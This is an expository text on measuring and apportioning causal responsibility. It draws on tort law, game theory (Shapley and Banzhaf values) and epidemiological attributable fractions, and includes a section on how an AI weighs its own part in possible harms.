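Under proportional liability, which is for cases where the court doesn't know who caused the harm, each of the two hunters in *Summers v. Tice* would have paid half. Courts more often award full damages if the defendant probably caused the harm, and nothing otherwise. Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*, shows how that can distort behaviour. Suppose there is a 10% background risk of an accident costing $1,000, and a factory adds another 30%, or $300 of expected harm. Investigators cannot trace the cause of two-thirds of the factory's accidents or half of the others. This leaves a 25% chance of an untraceable accident, and the factory causes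 80% of those. Under the usual test, it pays for all the untraceable accidents and for those traced to it, so it expects to pay $350 for $300 of harm.

Now suppose that investigators fail to trace only a fifth of the factory's accidents but three-quarters of the others. The probability that the factory caused an untraceable accident falls to 44%, so it pays for none of them, and its expected bill is $240. If it paid for untraceable accidents in proportion to that probability, its expected bill would be $300 in both cases, and the factory would run only when its benefits exceeded the harm it added.

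Shavell's model assumes that no accident has two causes. The 50% assigned to each hunter reflects the court's uncertainty about which one did all the damage. The pond and patch examples have no unknown sole cause to identify, so the rule cannot divide the outcome. When the cause is uncertain, as with many diseases, epidemiologists often estimate the probability of causation from relative risks.

The opioid litigation in the United States shows how these rules apply to a harm with many possible contributors, including drug companies, doctors who prescribed the painkillers, illegal dealers and patients who misused them. In *Causation and Apportionment Issues in Opioid Litigation*, Ausness (2021) argues that a court could have found Johnson & Johnson to be a cause under the NESS or substantial-factor tests, but not under the but-for test. Joint and several liability could then make one company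 pay for harm that many others helped to cause. Ausness considers this inappropriate for mass harms and recommends some form of market-share liability.

Courts normally use market-share liability when victims cannot tell whose product harmed them. If all the products were equally dangerous, charging each maker by its share of sales roughly matches the harm its product did across all the victims. Ausness does not expect identifying the product to be a problem in the opioid cases, so there market share would be a convention for dividing the damages. Sales figures do not show which company promoted its drugs most recklessly. They also cover only the companies that sold the drugs, so the court would still have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the doctors and dealers, whose actions the companies might argue broke the chain of causation.

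### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility by how close a contributor came to being decisive. Let N be the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the contributor. The contributor's degree of responsibility is then

1/(N + 1),

or 0 if the contributor was not a cause. This is where the figures for Halpern's two elections come from. At 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so N is 0 and the responsibility is 1. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so N is 5 and the responsibility is 1/6. At 1,001–0 it is 1/501.

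In the patch case, the outcome depends on A as things stand, so A gets 1. It would depend on B after one change, C not writing a patch, so B gets 1/2. C gets 1/2 for the same reason, and the total is 2.

Responsibility scores that total more than one are a problem only if someone uses them to divide something. Chockler and Halpern also use the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. The system cannot do without a component with responsibility 1, while a responsibility of 1/3 means that the system can survive two failures at once. Similarly, the software's owner can see from the figures for the patch that nobody could have covered for A, while B and C could cover for each other, and has no reason to add the figures up. But if the owner has $10,000 to share out, paying each person that fraction of it would cost $20,000.

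In cases like this, where nobody's act could have hindered the outcome, the total responsibility is always at least 1. If the smallest group whose absence would have prevented the outcome has k people, each of them has a responsibility of 1/k. Their responsibilities add up to 1, and any other causes add to that.

The owner could halve the figures to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 so that they add up to 1, but this kind of scaling removes most of the contrast the measure was meant to capture. The six winning voters in the close election have a total responsibility of 6, so each would get 1/6 after scaling. The eleven in the landslide have a total of 11/6, so each would get 1/11. Scaling therefore reduces the responsibility of a vote in the close election from six times that of a vote in the landslide to less than twice.

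The figures also depend on how much detail the model includes. Suppose it records that the maintainer merged B's patch and never used C's. The Halpern–Pearl test lets us hold C's patch unused without counting that as a change, so B's responsibility rises to 1 and C's falls to 0. But this means imagining a maintainer who has only C's patch and ignores it. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same difficulty in the Suzy and Billy example, and let the modeller rule out such situations as unreasonable. If we do that here, B's responsibility returns to 1/2 and C's stays at 0.

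### Degree of blame

A person's degree of blame is the responsibility they could have expected before acting. To calculate it, Chockler and Halpern take each situation the person thought possible, multiply its probability by the responsibility the person would have in it, and add up the results.

For each marksman in the firing squad with one live bullet, that gives 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. If C thought B had an even chance of writing a patch, the same calculation gives C 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, which is more than the 1/2 C gets with hindsight, because C's patch might have been the only one.

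A person's degree of blame can change a great deal with their beliefs. A marksman who is wrongly certain that his rifle holds a blank has no blame for the death he causes, while one who wrongly believes he has the bullet has blame 1 for firing a blank. Relying on people's actual beliefs would therefore reward them for not finding out what their actions might do. One remedy is to use the beliefs the person ought to have had. The formula works equally well with those, or with what the person came to believe afterwards. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these as relevant.

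### Degrees of causation

Braham and van Hees begin with the objection that being a cause, like being pregnant, does not come in degrees. They accept this for any particular set of conditions, since a person's act either is or isn't necessary for that set to be sufficient for the outcome. But one person's act may be necessary in more sets than another's, so they measure each person's overall contribution by counting those sets. Their preferred measure generalises the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power.

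For the patch, the sufficient sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. A is necessary in all three, B only in the first and C only in the second. That makes five instances of necessity, so A gets 3/5 and B and C get 1/5 each.

The usual version of the NESS test requires every member of a set to be necessary, so it would exclude the third set, which contains a spare patch. A would then be necessary in two sets, and B and C in one each, for shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both versions of the test pick out the same causes here. For measuring contribution, Braham and van Hees prefer the version that allows spare members, and they found little justification for the stricter one beyond its intuitive appeal.

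Counting sets can distinguish between contributors who have the same degree of responsibility. The bridge in the previous section collapsed under a train because three people had left loads of 6, 3 and 3 units on it. Each load would have been decisive after one change, so each person has a responsibility of 1/2. But the 6-unit load was necessary in three sufficient sets, one containing only that load and the train, and two that also contained one of the small loads. Each small load was necessary only in the set containing both small loads and the train. The shares are again 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

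The count still depends on what we treat as one contribution. In an example from Braham and van Hees, one firm emits two toxins into a river, another emits a third, and the harm requires all three. Each firm gets half if we count firms, but the first gets two-thirds if we count toxins. They say it is not obvious whether the two firms' contributions should count as equal.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, deny that particular causes come in degrees. They point out that rival measures can give very different answers. Suppose lightning starts a forest fire while a careless smoker is nearby. Oxygen made more difference than the lightning, because no fire could have started without oxygen, whereas the smoker might have started one without the lightning. But the lightning came much closer to being enough on its own, since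 forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn. They are also not persuaded by experiments in which people choose the middle of a scale when asked about causes. In one, people were less confident about those answers, which suggests they were expressing doubt about whether something was a cause.

They propose basing shares on something else that does come in degrees, such as the amount of harm. If two people each pour ten litres of toxic liquid towards a lake, and all of one person's liquid reaches the water but only a drop of the other's does, the first person caused more pollution. We can blame that person more without saying he was more of a cause. This works well for pollution, but it doesn't help with the patch, because the flaw is either open or closed and nobody closed more of it than anyone else. Someone still has to choose what to base the shares on. An AI that gives A 60% of the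 credit can truthfully say that A accounts for three of the five instances in which someone was necessary, but it should also say that it based the shares on a count of those instances.

### When the AI is one of the contributors

An AI may also have to weigh its own part in a harm before acting. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, lists factors to consider when a request could lead to harm. One is the counterfactual impact of helping, which is small if the information is freely available. Another is whether Claude would be the "proximate cause", meaning that it would cause the harm directly rather than help a human who does. Anthropic adds that being a distant cause isn't good either.

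Counterfactual impact is the idea behind the but-for test and has the same weakness. If several AI systems would all answer a dangerous question, each can reason that the user would get the answer anyway. Under the Halpern–Pearl test, the system that answered is still a cause of what followed, because the others did not answer. Anthropic wants Claude to hesitate over a request for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases, even if the user could find them elsewhere. Its reason, that supplying them without hesitation would be out of character for Claude, does not depend on causal shares.

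Treating distant causes as less culpable than direct ones resembles a legal argument the opioid companies might use, that someone else's free choice came between their act and the harm. Anthropic's example is a locksmith, who is more culpable for breaking into a house than for teaching a lockpicking class to a student who then breaks into one.

Other parts of the constitution are closer to the degree of blame. Claude bears less responsibility if someone deceived it, and it behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible reading of the information it had. Anthropic suggests that Claude judge a request by imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million would misuse them, and help with others even if most users meant harm, because the possible harm is small. The best response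 therefore depends on both the severity and the likelihood of harm, much like the expected losses in Shavell's model.

The constitution has no formula like 1/(N + 1) and doesn't assign shares that add up to one. Claude doesn't need shares to decide whether to help, since that depends on the costs and benefits of helping. But Claude does need some way to weigh the factors against each other. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi praises the constitution's list of factors but calls it "very vague" about how to weigh them. For example, if an AI agent deletes records that another program was about to delete anyway, the agent is the proximate cause of the loss but has almost no counterfactual impact, and the constitution doesn't rank either factor above the other.

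## The Shapley value

The degrees of responsibility in the patch case add up to 2, and Braham and van Hees's counts become shares only when divided by their total. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule whose shares add up to the whole outcome without scaling. He devised it for games in which players can earn more together than apart, and economists have long used it to divide the costs and profits of joint ventures.

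### Averaging over orders of arrival

A contributor's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when they join, taken over every order in which the contributors could arrive. In any one order, these changes add up to the whole outcome, but choosing a single order would be arbitrary. For example, if A achieves nothing alone but achieves the whole outcome with either B or C, then B gets all the credit in the order A, B, C and none in the order A, C, B.

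| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The general formula groups the orders by who is already there when contributor i arrives. With n contributors, i's share is the sum, over every set S that does not include i, of

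|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here |S| is the number of contributors in S, and n! is the number of orders in which n people can arrive (6 for three people). The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and everyone else can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The fraction is therefore the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Only B arrives before A in 1/6 of the orders, only C in 1/6, and both in 1/3. A completes the fix in all of these orders, which again gives 2/3.

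In their paper on overdetermination, Ferey and Dehez get the same shares for the salmon pond. The firm that released 50 units would owe $60,000 of the $90,000 damages, and the other two $15,000 each.

### Four axioms

The usual argument for averaging over orders is that it is the only rule that satisfies the following four conditions, or axioms, for every value function v that is 0 when nobody acts.

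- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole outcome. This rules out the leave-one-out measure and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility.
- *Symmetry*: two contributors who add the same amount to every set get the same share. This rules out giving B more than C because B submitted a patch first.
- *Null player*: a contributor who adds nothing to any set gets nothing. This rules out an equal split among everyone on the list, which would charge Smith, the speeding driver on a distant highway, for Paul's car.
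- *Additivity*: dividing two outcomes separately gives each contributor the same total as dividing them together. This rules out Braham and van Hees's shares.

To see why it rules them out, suppose the software had a second flaw, which B found and fixed alone, and the owner pays $10,000 per flaw. Braham and van Hees's shares give A $6,000 and B and C $2,000 each for the first flaw. B also gets all $10,000 for the second, which brings B's total to $12,000. If the owner instead treats the two flaws as one $20,000 job and adds up the marginal contributions to it, the total is 9, of which A has 3, B has 5 and C has 1. B's payment falls to $11,111, while A and C gain from a flaw they had nothing to do with. The Shapley value gives B $11,667 either way.

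The axioms also give the shares for the patch without any orders. Compare two bundles of jobs, where each job is worth 1:

1. One job needs A and B, and another needs A and C.
2. One job is the patch case, and another needs all three people.

Both bundles are worth 1 if only A and B act, 1 if only A and C act, 2 if all three act, and 0 otherwise. Because their value functions are the same, each person must get the same total from both. In the first bundle, the two people needed for each job split its credit equally, so A gets 1 and B and C get 1/2 each. In the second, each person gets 1/3 for the job that needs all three, which leaves 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C as their shares of the patch.

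### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to each set a contributor could join, instead of to each order. A could join four sets and changes the outcome in three of them, so A gets 3/4. B and C each change the outcome in one of four, so each gets 1/4. Each figure is the probability that the person would be decisive if each of the others tossed a coin to decide whether to act.

The total is 5/4, so the Banzhaf value violates efficiency, though it satisfies the other three axioms. Scaling the figures to add up to 1 gives Braham and van Hees's 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, but then additivity fails. The unscaled figures are useful for showing how often each person would matter, but an owner who used them to divide $10,000 would have to pay out $12,500.

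### Damages, the core and weights

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, apply the method to damages in tort law. Their value function assigns each group of wrongdoers its *potential damage*, the harm it would have caused if the others had not acted wrongfully. They call a judgment "unobjectionable" if every group pays at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage its participation added. Game theorists call the set of divisions that meet these conditions the *core*.

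The conditions work well for successive injuries, where one person's wrong worsens an injury that another caused. In *Webb v Barclays Bank*, an employee whose leg was weak from childhood polio fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008.

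The potential damage is £53,945 for the bank alone and £165,953 for the bank and the trust together. It is zero for the trust alone, because she would not have needed treatment without the fall. In the core, the bank therefore pays at least £53,945 and the trust at most £112,008. The Shapley value splits the £112,008 cost of the amputation equally, so the trust would pay £56,004. The court instead held the bank 25% responsible for the amputation and the trust 75%, so the trust owed £84,006.

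A *weighted Shapley value* replaces the Shapley value's equal splits with splits in proportion to the players' weights. In an example from *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026), one pair of players produces 60 and another produces 30, and player 2 belongs to both pairs. Player 2 gets 45 if all the weights are equal, and 60 if player 2 has twice the weight of each other player.

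Ferey and Dehez say that the court in *Webb* followed exactly the logic of a weighted Shapley value. It did, but a division of 60% and 40% would also have fit that logic. They explain that, for successive injuries, every division in the core corresponds to some set of weights. The match is therefore weak evidence that judges reason this way. The more useful idea is that causation sets limits on what each party can owe, and fault determines where between those limits the amount falls. They find the same two steps in the Restatement, which first divides damages by causation and then divides what is left by responsibility.

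With three successive wrongdoers who add damage d₁, d₂ and d₃, the unweighted Shapley payments are

first: d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3
second: d₂/2 + d₃/3
third: d₃/3.

Everyone shares the cost of the damage that came after their own wrong, and nobody pays for damage that came before it.

The core is much less helpful when causes are redundant. Each of the two campfires alone would have destroyed the lodge, so each camper would have to pay for all of it, and no division of the damages is in the core. In the salmon pond, the second and third firms each added nothing to the harm the other two would have done, so the only division in the core charges the first firm all $90,000. The but-for test gives the same result, which Ferey and Dehez, in their paper on overdetermination, say could hardly be considered fair. According to *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016), the Shapley value lies in the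 core when the game is "supermodular", meaning that each contributor adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. Substitutes don't meet this condition, because they add less to a larger set.

Weights for fault can also backfire in the pond. Suppose the second firm ignored a warning, so a court gives it a weight of 10 and the other two a weight of 1. The second firm's bill falls from $15,000 to $6,818, while the third firm's rises to $37,500, though it did nothing worse than before. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a larger weight makes a contributor more likely to arrive late in the orders. In *Webb*, whichever party arrives second completes the conditions for the amputation, so arriving late costs more. In the pond, the fish are usually already dead when the last firm arrives, so arriving late costs less. Ferey and Dehez recommend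 the weights for successive injuries, where this reversal cannot happen, and an AI should not apply them to cases like the pond.

### Outcomes that depend on chance

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, by Chunyan Mu and Muhammad Najib, extends the method to cases where v(S) is a probability. Its yes-or-no condition for responsibility resembles the NESS test. An agent is responsible if it belongs to some group whose behaviour guaranteed the outcome, and the other members would not have guaranteed it on their own.

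In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. Neither brakes, and they crash. Even if they had braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance. To calculate v(S), Mu and Najib keep the cars in S doing what they actually did and assume the others do whatever makes a crash least likely, which here means braking.

| Cars that behave as they did | Probability of a crash | Reason |
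| --- | --- | --- |
| both | 1 | neither brakes |
| the first only | 0.6 | the second brakes but may not stop |
| the second only | 0.2 | the first brakes but may not stop |
| neither | 0.12 | both brake and neither stops |

With two contributors there are two orders, so the shares are

first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The first car gets the larger share because it was more likely to stop if it braked. The shares add up to 0.88 because there would still have been a 12% risk if both cars had braked, and neither car is responsible for that remaining risk.

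The assumption about absent agents sets a demanding baseline, and we could choose a different one. If we compare the cars with drivers who brake only half the time, the shares fall to 0.36 and 0.16. For good outcomes, Mu and Najib suggest that we could assume the absent agents do their best to bring the outcome about. All eight values in the patch case would then be 1, because the absent people would always find and patch the flaw, so nobody would get any credit for fixing it.

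The two parts of the framework can also give different results. Suppose the second car brakes but slides into the first, which didn't brake. Nothing guaranteed this crash, so the first car is not responsible under the yes-or-no condition. But by not braking, it raised the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, so the formula gives it a responsibility of 0.48. For outcomes that depend on chance, it would make more sense to ask whether an agent made the outcome more likely.

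Responsibility can also change with how one describes the outcome. An agent's shares for two outcomes do not always add up to its share for one or the other happening, although Mu and Najib state that they do if the two cannot both happen and it is possible to avoid both. Suppose a driver must choose between two roads, one with a 90% chance of a delay from roadworks and the other with a 90% chance of a delay at a level crossing. If he takes the first, his responsibility is 0.9 for being delayed by roadworks, because he could have avoided them, and 0 for being delayed at the crossing. But his responsibility for being delayed at all is 0, because the risk was 90% on either road.

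### Too many sets to compute

An exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ set values, which is more than a billion for thirty contributors. As *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) notes, exact calculation is therefore generally impractical, but one can estimate the shares by sampling:

1. Pick an order of arrival at random.
2. Add the contributors one at a time in that order, and record how much the outcome changes with each.
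3. Repeat with new random orders, and average each contributor's changes.

Each order needs only one new value per contributor, so a thousand orders of thirty people need at most 30,000 values. The changes in each order add up to the whole outcome, so the estimated shares do too.

The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the patch case, it would be about 0.04 for B's share after 100 orders and 0.004 after 10,000. Small shares are harder to estimate. If a contributor is decisive in one order in a thousand, a sample of a thousand orders has a 37% chance of missing that contributor's effect. Sampling also doesn't correct errors in the values themselves.

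### The trouble with additivity

Critics find additivity the hardest axiom to justify. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) calls it a desirable technical property with arguably less normative appeal than the others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that the sum of two games is not an especially meaningful idea, and quotes a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient".

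Ferey and Dehez defend additivity with a case in which A and B pollute one fish farm, and B and C pollute another. They argue that B's total bill should not depend on whether a court hears the two claims together or separately. This is a good argument for adding up separate harms that really happened. But to derive the shares for the patch, we had to add an imaginary job that needed all three people. Someone could accept the fish farm argument and still wonder why a job that never existed should affect B's share.

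*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) derives the same formula without additivity. It keeps efficiency and symmetry and adds *strong monotonicity*, which requires that a contributor's share not fall if their marginal contribution to every set stays the same or rises. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses this approach to divide a group's blame among its members.

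Young's strong monotonicity condition is easier to defend to the people being paid. In the example with two flaws, A's marginal contributions are the same whether or not B fixes the second flaw, but under Braham and van Hees's shares A receives $6,000 in one case and $6,667 in the other. Under strong monotonicity, A's payment can't depend on B's separate work.

However, this argument assumes that only marginal contributions should matter. Someone who thinks that C deserves more for working harder, or that B deserves more because the maintainer merged B's patch, will reject symmetry before considering monotonicity. As Ferey and Dehez note, Young later pointed out that symmetry requires a judgment about what to treat as equal.

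### Orders that could not have happened

All of A's credit comes from the four orders, out of six, in which someone writes a patch before A has found the flaw. One could leave those orders out, since nobody can patch an unknown flaw. Lee and colleagues describe an existing version of the Shapley value that averages only over the orders that respect such constraints. If A must come first, only two orders remain, and in both the first patch completes the fix, so A gets 0 and B and C get 1/2 each.

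A weaker constraint changes the shares again. For a game with the same eight values, *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) reports shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when one of the two interchangeable players cannot arrive first, which leaves four possible orders.

Giving no credit to A, the only person nobody could have replaced, would be absurd. The orders are used to weight the sets, and they don't have to match the order of events. We can also sensibly ask what would have happened if B and C had been ready to help and nobody had found the flaw. But the constraint can be reasonable when a later contributor only copies an earlier one. If one training example is a copy of another, putting the original first gives the copy credit only for what it adds. An AI would need to know whether the later contributor built on the earlier one's work or duplicated it, and it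 may not be able to tell from the value function alone.

### Where the values come from

In the patch case, we observed only one of the eight values, the outcome when all three people acted. The other seven came from the causal model, and the formula takes them as given. Suppose C's patch, which the maintainer never used, would have had only an even chance of working. Then v(A, C) is 0.5 instead of 1. B's share doubles to 1/3, C's falls to 1/12 and A's falls to 7/12, although nobody did anything differently. An AI could find out which figures are right by testing C's patch.

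In other cases, the values come from a model of a whole market. *Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2022) shows how each price-fixing company's share of the damages depends on demand and costs. Napel and Welter find that the simpler rules legal practitioners suggest, which divide damages equally or by sales or profits, mostly give different answers.

For successive injuries, a court needs only the damage that each wrongdoer added, which it can often observe. Ferey and Dehez contrast this with asbestos cases, where several companies may have exposed the same worker over many years. The other exposures would still add to the risk if one were removed, so a court would need to know the risk from every combination of exposures. Because nobody can observe what would have happened to the worker under each combination, Ferey and Dehez suggest using epidemiological models of how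 the risk of disease rises with exposure, and treating the expected damage from each combination as its value.

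## Attributable fractions in epidemiology

Epidemiologists can estimate what proportion of lung cancers would not have occurred if nobody had smoked. This proportion, called the attributable fraction, describes a whole population, so it can be accurate even though epidemiologists can seldom say which cancers came from smoking.

### Levin's formula

The epidemiologist Morton Levin published the best-known formula in 1953. It needs the proportion of people exposed, p, and the relative risk, RR, which is the risk of disease among exposed people divided by the risk among the rest. Suppose there are N people, and those without the exposure have a risk of r. The exposed people produce pN × RR × r cases and the others (1 − p)N × r, which adds up to

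Nr × [1 + p(RR − 1)].

If nobody had been exposed, there would have been only Nr cases. Dividing the difference by the total gives

AF = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)].

A common exposure with a small effect can have a larger population attributable fraction than a rare one with a large effect. If half the population has an exposure that raises risk by 50%, the fraction is 20%, compared with about 8% for an exposure that multiplies risk by ten but that only 1% of people have.

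The derivation assumes that exposed people would have had the same risk as everyone else if they had not been exposed. That is often false. People who see a doctor often have more heart disease than people who don't, so the formula would blame doctors for some of it, as Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, point out. Modern definitions avoid this by comparing the actual population with the same population after an intervention. Leaving out the time limit that Webster (2022), in *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, includes, the definition is

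AF = [P(Y = 1) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))] / P(Y = 1).

Here Y = 1 means a person has the disease, and do(X = 0) means we set everyone's exposure to zero and let the consequences follow. We did the same with the patch when we set B to 0 and left the other equations unchanged.

To estimate this without an experiment, researchers must measure enough about people's backgrounds that exposure is as good as random among people with the same background. Ferguson and O'Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, add that every kind of person must have some chance of being unexposed, that the statistical model must be right, and that it must be clear what removing the exposure means. The last condition can be surprisingly hard to meet. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, criticise an estimate of how many British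 breast cancers come from shift work, partly because it compares Britain with a society in which nobody works shifts.

### When the fractions don't add up

Suppose a town has 10,000 workers with a 1% background risk of a disease. Of these workers, 20% handle a solvent that doubles the risk, 30% breathe a dust that triples it, and nobody does both. The numbers are as follows.

| Workers | Number | Risk | Cases | Cases without either exposure |
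| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solvent | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 20 |
| Dust | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 30 |
| Neither | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 180 | 100 |

Removing both exposures would prevent 80 of the 180 cases, a fraction of 0.444. But Levin's formula gives 0.2/1.2 = 0.167 for the solvent and 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 for the dust, which add up to 0.542.

In this example, removing the solvent alone would prevent 20 cases, or 0.111 of the total, and removing the dust alone would prevent 60, or 0.333. Those fractions do add up to 0.444. Levin's formula overstates the solvent's fraction because it applies a 1% risk to everyone who doesn't handle the solvent, which ignores the dust and implies a total of 120 cases. Erren and Morfeld, who published these figures, conclude that attributable fractions need not add up even when no one has more than one exposure, but the discrepancy here comes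 from the formula.

A formula named after the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen avoids the mistake by using the proportion of *cases* who were exposed, q:

AF = q(RR − 1) / RR.

For the solvent this is 40/180 × 1/2 = 0.111, and for the dust 90/180 × 2/3 = 0.333. The difference matters because published relative risks are usually adjusted for age and other factors, and Levin's formula is unreliable with adjusted figures. Erren and Morfeld cite simulations in which the error was around 20%.

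The fractions can also fail to add up for a reason no formula can remove. Suppose the two exposures are independent, so that 600 workers have both, and that the risks multiply, so that those 600 have a risk of 6%. There are now 192 cases. Levin's formula is correct here, and removing the solvent alone would prevent 32 cases (0.167), while removing the dust alone would prevent 72 (0.375). These add up to 104, but removing both would prevent only 92. Twelve of the cases among workers with both exposures would disappear if either exposure did, so they are counted twice, just as the patch was when A and B both got full credit for it.

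### Sequential and average fractions

One way to avoid counting cases twice is to remove the exposures one after another and credit each with the additional cases its removal prevents. Epidemiologists call the result a *sequential attributable fraction*. Let u(S) be the proportion of cases that we would prevent by removing all the risk factors in the set S. The sequential fraction for risk factor j, after the removal of S, is

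u(S with j) − u(S).

It depends on the order, as the workers with overlapping exposures show.

| Order of removal | Cases credited to the solvent | Cases credited to the dust | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solvent, then dust | 32 | 60 | 92 |
| Dust, then solvent | 20 | 72 | 92 |
| Average | 26 | 66 | 92 |

In 1995, Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed averaging over every order, which gives the *average attributable fraction*. Here it is 26/192, or 13.5%, for the solvent and 34.4% for the dust. The sequential fraction is a marginal contribution and the average covers all orders, so the average attributable fraction is the Shapley value of u. Removing risk factors instead of adding them gives the same result, because each order of removal is an order of arrival reversed. For a hundred flaws like the one in the patch case, the ordinary attributable fractions would match the leave-one-out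 figures, and the average fractions would match the Shapley shares.

The choice of method can change the answer a great deal with real data. *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* (Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke, 2009) uses National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) data on 2,217 Americans aged 40 or over, of whom 279 had heart disease. The figures below are percentages of those cases.

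| Risk factor | Levin | Levin, adjusted | Sequential, age removed first | Sequential, diabetes removed first | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age 60 or over | 65.2 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 13.3 | 30.9 |
| Male | 33.6 | 22.8 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| Hypertension | 50.9 | 33.6 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| High total cholesterol | 33.8 | 23.0 | 5.5 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Low HDL cholesterol | 21.8 | 17.3 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 7.1 |
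| Smoking | 34.1 | 26.3 | 3.9 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| Diabetes | 20.4 | 12.2 | 1.3 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Sum | 259.8 | 194.0 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

The two sequential columns use the same statistical model but remove the risk factors in opposite orders. Smoking accounts for five times as much heart disease in one column as in the other. The average covers all 5,040 possible orders.

Rückinger and colleagues consider the average fractions the most plausible because they don't add up to more than 100%. That is a reason to use them for dividing the cases among risk factors, but not for deciding what to do about hypertension. A health ministry that could eliminate only hypertension would want to know how many cases that would prevent. Another method in the same study, which adjusts for the other risk factors without dividing the overlap among them, puts this at 36% of cases. A ministry that used the average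 fraction, 16%, would underestimate the benefit by more than half. The analysis also attributes 31% of the cases to being 60 or over, which no policy can change.

### When one risk factor causes another

Smoking can raise blood pressure, and high blood pressure can cause heart disease. If nobody smoked, fewer people would have high blood pressure, so a later blood-pressure programme would have less heart disease to prevent. Ferguson and colleagues note that the usual calculation, including the one in their own earlier software, omits this effect because it sets smoking to zero for everyone in the data but leaves their blood pressure unchanged.

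As an extreme case, suppose a town had 100 heart attacks, all among smokers whose smoking had raised their blood pressure, and none would have happened at normal blood pressure.

| Method | Smoking | High blood pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average fraction, with blood pressure held fixed when smoking is removed | 0% | 100% |
| Average fraction, with blood pressure allowed to fall | 50% | 50% |
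| Removal in causal order | 100% | 0% |

Ferguson and colleagues recommend the method in the middle row. They draw a diagram of which factors affect which, estimate each link from the data, and simulate new values for everything further down the chain each time they remove a factor. When they applied this method to a study of stroke in 32 countries, they assumed that behaviour such as smoking affects physical measures such as blood pressure, and that these in turn affect conditions such as diabetes. They found evidence that ignoring these links distorts average fractions less than sequential ones, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, although the errors in the extreme case above don't cancel at all.

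In *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, Mason and Tu (2008) prefer the method in the bottom row. In their example, smoking during pregnancy lowers a baby's birthweight, which raises the risk of a learning disability. They credit smoking with its whole effect and birthweight with whatever remains. This is a sensible way to measure how much low birthweight matters apart from smoking, but it is as much a choice as averaging. When we restricted the Shapley value to orders in which A arrived first, A got nothing for the patch. If we instead remove A first, A gets everything. Averaging over all orders hides this difference, but anyone who fixes the order has to decide whether to add the causes or remove them.

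### Cases that an exposure only brought forward

The fractions described so far count the cases that an exposure added. They leave out people who would have become ill anyway, but later. Erren and Morfeld point out that everyone dies exactly once, so no exposure can add deaths to a study of deaths from all causes that runs for long enough.

Sander Greenland and James Robins therefore distinguished two quantities in the 1980s. The *excess fraction* is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred within the period without the exposure. The *aetiologic fraction* is the proportion in which the exposure played a part, including cases it only brought forward. Some epidemiologists have used "etiologic fraction" for the excess fraction, so it helps to check which quantity a study reports. If C's patch would have closed the flaw a day after B's did, B's patch has an excess fraction of 0 but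 an aetiologic fraction of 1.

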